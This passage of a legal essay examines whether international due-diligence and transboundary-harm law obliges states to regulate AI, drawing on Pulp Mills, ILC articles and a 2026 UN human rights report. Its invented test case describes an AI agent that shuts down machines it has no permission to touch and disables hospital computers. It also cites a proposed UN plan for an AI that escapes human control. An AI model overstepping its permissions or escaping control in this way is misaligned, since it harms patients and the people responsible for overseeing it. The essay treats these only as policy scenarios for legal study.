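John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects that such regulation would do more harm than good. In a 2022 book chapter that Druzin and colleagues quote, he sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether the existential threat is real. In his view, regulation would delay the benefits, so governments should wait until they know more. McGinnis draws on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong forms of precaution as paralysing because both acting and failing to act carry risks.

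One of Druzin and colleagues' two replies concerns the words "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration. A cost-effectiveness test identifies the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety, while a cost-benefit test assesses whether that level is worth its cost. On their reading, a government may choose the cheapest adequate measure but may not use the benefits of AI as a reason to do nothing.

Their other reply is that Sunstein does not support McGinnis's conclusion. In the same book, Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". For these he recommends what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, with a large margin of safety, and would let regulators act on less evidence that harm is probable.

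This is a fair answer to McGinnis's use of Sunstein, but it is in tension with the start of their article, where they report that researchers put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If those estimates are credible, Sunstein's exception for unknown probabilities does not apply, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might favour regulation anyway. If they are not credible, the exception can apply, but the evidence of danger is weaker. In either case, Sunstein was writing about sound policy, so his principle may show that regulating AI is reasonable, but it cannot show that international law requires it.

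McGinnis's case for waiting also depends on whether governments can correct a mistake later. Druzin and colleagues think that governments may not be able to do so with AI.

### Other routes to a duty

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, makes a more cautious claim. In September 2025 it published *AI Agents & Global Governance*, a policy brief on AI systems that can act with little human supervision, and it summarised its position in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article in Just Security. The article states without qualification that international law forbids states to use AI agents to undermine other states' sovereignty, but says only that the law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow others to develop and deploy agents on their territory. This duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states, whether an agent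 malfunctioned or somebody misused it.

The Partnership gives two reasons for doubting that states would have to answer for such harm. The first is that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. The second is that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and agents may behave unpredictably. Attribution is less of an obstacle under a due diligence rule, because the state answers for its own failure to regulate, as Uruguay would have done if it had not supervised Botnia. Foreseeability is the more serious problem. A government might foresee that AI agents will cause accidents of some kind but not foresee a particular accident, and it is unclear which kind of foresight the law requires.

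Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, wants governments to prepare for prevention failing. According to NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, which summarises his article in *TIME*, he proposes a UN-backed emergency plan for an AI system that escapes human control. The plan would set out warning signs, triggers for a response and measures for shutting the system down, and would name a single authorised channel for communicating with it. Truby invokes due diligence, the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection of life to support coordinated action, which is a more modest use of the law than deriving a duty to regulate from it.

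The UN human rights office has gone furthest in saying that states already owe a duty of due diligence over AI. Its report A/HRC/62/33, published on 18 June 2026, responds to *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution that the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca writes that the report's central thesis applies a much older standard to AI. By his account, the High Commissioner holds that opaque, large-scale and increasingly autonomous systems call for more care from states. A state is responsible for what it ought to know, so it cannot plead ignorance of risks that scientists have documented.

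OHCHR's recommendations are more specific than anything in Druzin and colleagues' article. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use, and reports that states must regulate private developers as well as their own agencies. According to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, OHCHR also wants states to avoid or prohibit the use of AI in high-risk areas such as policing, border control, welfare and military operations when they cannot effectively reduce the risks.

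García Salamanca thinks this combination of foreseeability and precaution "effectively shifts the burden of proof" onto states, which would have to show that deployment is safe. A state may well have to show its own citizens that a welfare algorithm is safe before using it, but under the Pulp Mills ruling, another government that sued it over cross-border harm would still have to prove its case. García Salamanca also notes that the report proposes no binding way to enforce these duties.

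The office can show that harm is foreseeable more easily than Druzin and colleagues can, because many of the harms it describes, such as discriminatory decisions and automated errors, have already happened and are well documented. Most of them affect people inside the country that uses the system, so the report gives weaker support to a duty towards people abroad, although it does call for international cooperation on cross-border risks. In September 2026 the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, warned of an existential risk to humanity, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026). A week later he wrote to governments and to the companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, urging them to act, as The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported. These warnings make it harder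 for a government to say it was not warned, but they do not settle the scientific dispute.

### Who relies on the judgment

These writings make less use of Pulp Mills than its content would justify. Druzin and colleagues cite it only for a ruling that goes against their argument. The Partnership on AI's article in Just Security relies on a general duty of due diligence and names no cases. The NUS Centre for International Law mentions only general principles in its summary of Truby's proposal. García Salamanca traces the UN report's reasoning to Trail Smelter, Corfu Channel and a 2025 opinion of the Inter-American Court on the climate emergency, but does not mention Pulp Mills.

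In an earlier article, *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), Castel and Castel argued that AI more intelligent than humans should be the "common heritage of mankind", a status that the law of the sea gives to the deep seabed. No state or company could then appropriate it, and an international authority would license its developers. This proposal does not rely on the no-harm rule. States would have to create the system by agreement, whereas the due diligence argument relies on duties they already have.

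The judgment applies most directly to AI data centres. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* uses data on 247 projects announced between 2018 and 2025 to study the carbon emissions and water stress associated with data centres, and considers them under the rules on cross-border harm and due diligence. A data centre that draws heavily on a shared river is close to the facts of Pulp Mills, so a lawyer could invoke the EIA requirement without first extending it beyond the environment. But that claim would concern the centre's water and electricity use, and would leave open what a state owes its neighbours for the behaviour of the AI systems running there.

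## Testing the duty against an AI accident

Suppose a company in State A builds an AI agent to maintain computer networks. A government institute in State A tests the agent and warns that it sometimes shuts down machines it has no permission to touch. State A has no law that would let officials delay the release, and the company goes ahead. Some weeks later a contractor in State B runs the agent on a network that connects several hospitals, and the agent disables their computers. Surgeons cancel operations, and some patients come to harm. Nobody in State A intended this, but State B claims that State A broke international law by allowing the release.

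### Pollution and software

State B would have an easier claim if the company's data centre had done the damage. Suppose the centre took cooling water from a river the two states share and returned it warm enough to kill fish. State A would have had to assess the project before construction, notify State B if the assessment confirmed a significant risk, and monitor the river afterwards. State B could take its own samples downstream, as Argentina did. The two governments might argue about the readings, but they would be unlikely to dispute that the rules in Pulp Mills apply.

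The agent caused no pollution, so State B needs a rule that covers more than environmental harm. One candidate is the 2001 *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes its development. The articles protect people and property as well as the environment, so injured patients and disabled computers would count as harm. The ILC chose not to list the activities covered, because new technology would soon put any list out of date. But Article 1 limits the articles to activities that risk causing significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences".

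The ILC adopted this limit to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies, such as a change in interest rates that ruins a neighbour's exporters. According to its commentary, the activity itself should have a physical quality that causes the harm, such as the smoke produced by smelting. State B could argue that the agent ran on physical machines, stopped other machines and left patients with bodily injuries. State A would reply that the harm came from the instructions the agent sent rather than from any physical property of the software.

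State A's reading is closer to the commentary, but State B's is closer to the purpose of the limit, since a software failure that shuts hospitals is far more like an industrial accident than like monetary policy. The articles are not a treaty, and Pemmaraju, who led the final stage of the work, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly merely "took note" of them. A court could therefore go beyond them, but it would need evidence that states accept a wider duty.

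### A general duty of due diligence

Corfu Channel is the main authority for a wider duty. In that case, the ICJ said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the "rights of other States". It did not mention the environment or physical consequences in stating this rule. Read broadly, the rule obliges every state to exercise due diligence over any activity on its territory that may violate another state's rights.

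McDonald (2019), writing as a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, rejects that reading. He argues that international law contains no free-standing duty of due diligence, only particular rules that require a certain level of care. Albania's duty to warn ships came from three such rules, and Uruguay's duties came from a river treaty and environmental law. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ warned that its account of the duty to prevent genocide did not set out "a general jurisprudence" for every duty of prevention.

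The genocide judgment is good evidence against copying the content of one duty into another. McDonald's account of Corfu Channel is less persuasive, because one of the three rules, on harmful uses of territory, is the one that supporters of a general duty rely on. He also worries that governments, which do much careful fact-finding voluntarily, might do less if lawyers treated every step as proof of a legal obligation. In the invented case, State A might have avoided trouble by never setting up a testing institute, unless the law also penalises a state for failing to investigate.

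Even under the broad reading, the duty protects only rights. McDonald quotes the legal scholar Sarah Heathcote, who distinguishes established rights from "mere interests" and gives the example of a state that fails to stop a banking collapse from spreading abroad. State B would probably invoke its sovereignty over its own territory, and would have to explain why an accident caused by a private company's software violates that right.

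The 2025 climate opinion has not settled whether due diligence is a free-standing duty or only a standard for performing other obligations. According to one reading published on Verfassungsblog, the ICJ made clear that it is only a standard. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, told European governments' legal advisers that the opinion had not addressed the legal character of due diligence. She found both versions in state practice and traced the free-standing duty to 19th-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners. Her view is safer because the Court was discussing environmental harm when it called due diligence a standard of conduct.

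The ILC added the whole subject to its programme in 2025, and Ridings leads the study. The Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2026) announced a lecture in which she would ask whether the Court had made possible a general duty not to harm other states' "rights and interests". Under such a duty, State B would no longer have to show that the accident violated a right.

### Cyber due diligence

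States have argued about the broad reading most directly in negotiations on cybersecurity. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the debate to a group of government experts that agreed on a voluntary norm in 2015. The norm says states should not knowingly let anyone use information technology to commit "internationally wrongful acts" from their territory. Some states argue that international law already makes this binding, but others do not accept that. Governments also disagree about how much knowledge triggers the duty, how serious the harm must be and what a state must then do. Digital Watch reported that during UN talks on a later text, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that it did not adequately reflect their discussions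 of due diligence.

The norm would not help State B much even if it were binding. It is aimed at wrongful acts such as hacking, and an accidental shutdown by a commercial product may not be one. In 2021 the experts added that a state has the necessary knowledge when it is aware, or has been notified in good faith, that a wrongful act is being carried out from its territory. A warning before release does not fit that description. The experts also said states need not monitor all computer activity on their territory.

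The norm becomes more useful once the accident has begun. If State B reports the first hospital failure and State A can make the company cut off the agent's access, then under the experts' text State A would be expected to take reasonable and feasible steps to stop the damage. If it does not, it could be at fault for later failures, even if it was not at fault for the first.

### The ILC study

In her first report to the ILC, dated 4 March 2026, Ridings surveyed the history of due diligence but did not settle its legal character. UNIDIR notes that she proposes to identify elements of due diligence common to all fields, potentially including cyberspace.

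When the Commission debated the report in July, one of its members, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, warned against building general rules out of environmental law. He thought some elements might be too closely tied to that field to apply elsewhere without "distortion", though he accepted that it has the most detailed practice and is a tempting template. He wanted the fields properly compared first, and added that the International Law Association, a scholarly body, had ended its study group on the subject for lack of a workable method.

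Oyarzábal also suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty of prevention as its environmental version, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state had complied. This would help State B, because the no-harm rule could cover harm to hospitals. But he places the EIA requirement and the threshold of "significant" harm in the environmental version. State B could then accuse State A of carelessness but could not point to a settled duty to carry out an assessment before release.

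The General Assembly's legal committee began its debate on the ILC's work on 26 October 2026. Ridings writes in *International Law Commission* that governments have been asked for examples of their practice for her second report. Their submissions on software and AI could be important evidence of custom.

### Rare disasters

State A might argue that the accident was too unlikely to require action. If the 2001 articles apply, low probability alone is not a defence, because they define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. In August 2025 the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted a similar definition for the environment beyond national borders.

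The duty focuses on prevention because, as the ILC observed, compensation often cannot restore what an accident destroys. The ILC also deliberately included "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely cause accidents but do grave harm when they do. A test based only on probability would exempt many of the activities that most need supervision.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of spreading through hospital networks worldwide and causing $500 billion in damage. Multiplying the probability by the damage gives an expected loss of $500 million. Another product with a 1-in-2 chance of causing $1 million in damage abroad would have an expected loss of $500,000. The agent is far less likely to cause harm, but its expected loss is a thousand times larger.

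Neither the ILC nor the ICJ tells governments to do this multiplication. In the Court's view, the required care rises with both probability and severity, which supports the same conclusion but doesn't give a number. The calculation also depends heavily on the estimate of probability. If the true chance of the worldwide failure were 1 in a million, the agent's expected loss would fall to $500,000, the same as the other product's. A new kind of AI agent has no record of past failures like the one engineers can study for dams, and competent testers could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand.

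### What State A knew

State A knew from its own institute's warning that the agent had a dangerous tendency, but the testers did not mention hospitals or State B. Albania, by contrast, knew exactly where the danger lay. State A's knowledge would probably be enough under the duty of prevention, which concerns risks and does not require anyone to predict a particular accident, but probably not under the narrower cyber norm.

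The case is harder if the only warning was in the company's files, because a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew what a company there knew. The ILC struggled with this problem while drafting the 2001 articles. Pemmaraju recounts that Julio Barbosa, the official then leading the work, proposed in 1989 that a state be held accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. Barbosa later proposed presuming such knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary.

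Many developing countries objected. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. A poor government may have no practical means of understanding the risks of a foreign multinational's plant. The objection would help a state that only hosts servers for a foreign AI company, but it would give less protection to a wealthy state with its own testers. Oyarzábal similarly notes that under the "ought to have known" standard, better technology raises the level of knowledge expected of a state.

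General ignorance of AI's risks would be a poor excuse by late 2026, after the UN human rights office's report on AI and the High Commissioner's warnings to governments. State A would not have learned from these that one company's agent would shut down hospital computers, but they make it harder for State A to justify having no means of finding out.

State A must also show what it did with its knowledge. It cannot simply reply that officials had no legal power to intervene. According to Pemmaraju, even those in the ILC who took a more lenient view expected every government to have a minimum of vigilance, a permanent legal system and enough resources to meet its international obligations. If State A had required a safeguard and checked that it worked, and the safeguard had then failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, State A would probably have met its duty even though the hospitals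 suffered the same damage.

### An impact assessment for AI

An AI counterpart to the EIA would begin with testing before release. Testers would need to run this agent on copies of realistic networks, including hospital networks, and check whether it stayed within its permissions and whether operators could stop it. The ILC observed that the risk of most activities depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation. Testing only the underlying model could therefore miss the danger, because a model that is harmless when drafting letters might be dangerous when it controls a network.

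Monitoring would continue after release, as it does at a pulp mill. The company would report serious incidents, and State A could order it to suspend the agent. Unlike a mill, software can change every week, so regulators would have to decide which updates are large enough to need a new assessment.

Notifying other states is harder. Uruguay had one neighbour to inform, but customers in almost any country might use the agent. State A could send a general notice to all governments and a detailed one to the governments of countries where the company planned to sell the agent. Too much detail about the flaw might help attackers, so State A might reasonably withhold some until the company had a fix. Under the 2001 articles, states likely to be affected may help manage the risk but have no veto. State B could therefore press for safeguards for its hospitals but could not block the release.

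If a court followed the approach of Pulp Mills, State A would largely decide the content of its own assessment. Pemmaraju explains that the ILC, too, thought it impossible to suggest a uniform format, since countries' standards differ and any assessment based on uncertain science is partly subjective. Both reasons apply strongly to AI. A government could run a few weak tests and call them an assessment, and State B would have to persuade judges that the tests fell below due diligence. Agreed international testing standards, even non-binding ones, would give the judges a benchmark for those tests.

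### Evidence and causation

State B carries the burden of proof, but most of the evidence is in State A. The company holds the test results, the records of what the agent did and the model itself, and State A may treat some of this as a state secret. The ICJ can request documents but cannot effectively force a government to hand them over. In Corfu Channel, the United Kingdom refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. State B could still rely on circumstantial evidence, as the United Kingdom did, and would have its own hospitals' computer logs, though a leaked copy of the institute's warning might be stronger evidence than either.

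The 2001 articles contain a partial remedy. If two states cannot settle a dispute, either may demand an impartial fact-finding commission. If one refuses to nominate a member, the UN Secretary-General can appoint a single commissioner at the other's request. The states must consider the findings in good faith. But State A has never agreed to be bound by the articles, so it could refuse to take part.

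To establish causation, State B would also have to prove that the agent disabled the computers, which it may be able to do from the logs, and that proper care by State A would have prevented this. The second point can be hard to prove. In the Bosnia judgment, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, but awarded no compensation for that failure because it was not certain enough that Serbia's compliance would have averted the killings. State B's case is stronger in one respect, because the institute had identified the fault before release. If a delay would have allowed the company to repair the fault, the link between State A's lack of care and the harm is fairly direct.

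Other states may share the blame. A programmer in State C might have written a faulty component, and State D might host the servers. State B's own contractor might have given the agent far too much access, which could reduce any award. The climate opinion supports suing State A for its own failure even when others contributed. Papadaki's *In a general manner* notes that a separate ILC report on reparations reads the opinion as pointing towards global sums and equitable considerations when many parties are injured and many are responsible. On that reading, judges could award a reasonable total without calculating every loss, but they would still have to find that State A's failure caused some of the damage.

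If the contractor had noticed the fault in time and no hospital had lost a computer, early ILC drafts would have left State B with no claim. Pemmaraju records that the original 1980s outline gave no right of action for skipping the required steps, and that Barbosa would have allowed redress only if harm followed. The ICJ now takes the position that a state can breach its duty without causing damage. If that position extends to AI, State B could obtain a declaration that State A acted wrongfully, and possibly an order to end the breach if the agent were still on sale.

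### Choice of court

State B can bring State A before the ICJ only with State A's consent. The two countries with the leading AI companies have not given general consent. The United States withdrew its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no acceptance in force. State B would need a special agreement or a treaty with a clause like Article 60 of the 1975 Statute. Papadaki points out that consent is necessary even for duties owed to the whole international community, such as those on climate. No court has said that states owe such duties over software safety.

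The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without State A's consent. The judges could say whether the duty of prevention extends beyond the environment and what level of care AI requires, but they would be unlikely to decide whether State A had broken the law. Papadaki writes that in the climate opinion, the Court interpreted the questions broadly and avoided judging particular groups of states. She also reports criticism that the Court had said too little about the difficulties of litigation and might give "false hopes". An equally general opinion on AI would help governments draft laws, but it would not compensate State B's hospitals.

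Injured patients could turn to human rights bodies, which hear complaints from individuals. They would have to show that State A owed duties to people abroad, and the Inter-American Court accepts such duties more readily than the European Court of Human Rights. Oyarzábal observes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies to prevent violations in other countries. Claims against the leading AI states would again be difficult to bring. The United States has not accepted individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee or the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court, and China has not ratified the Covenant that the Committee supervises.

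If State A exercised due diligence, none of these bodies could hold it responsible for failing to prevent the accident, however great the damage. The hospitals would have to seek compensation from the company. In 2006 the ILC adopted separate principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities. They encourage states to make operators liable without proof of fault, but they are not binding either.
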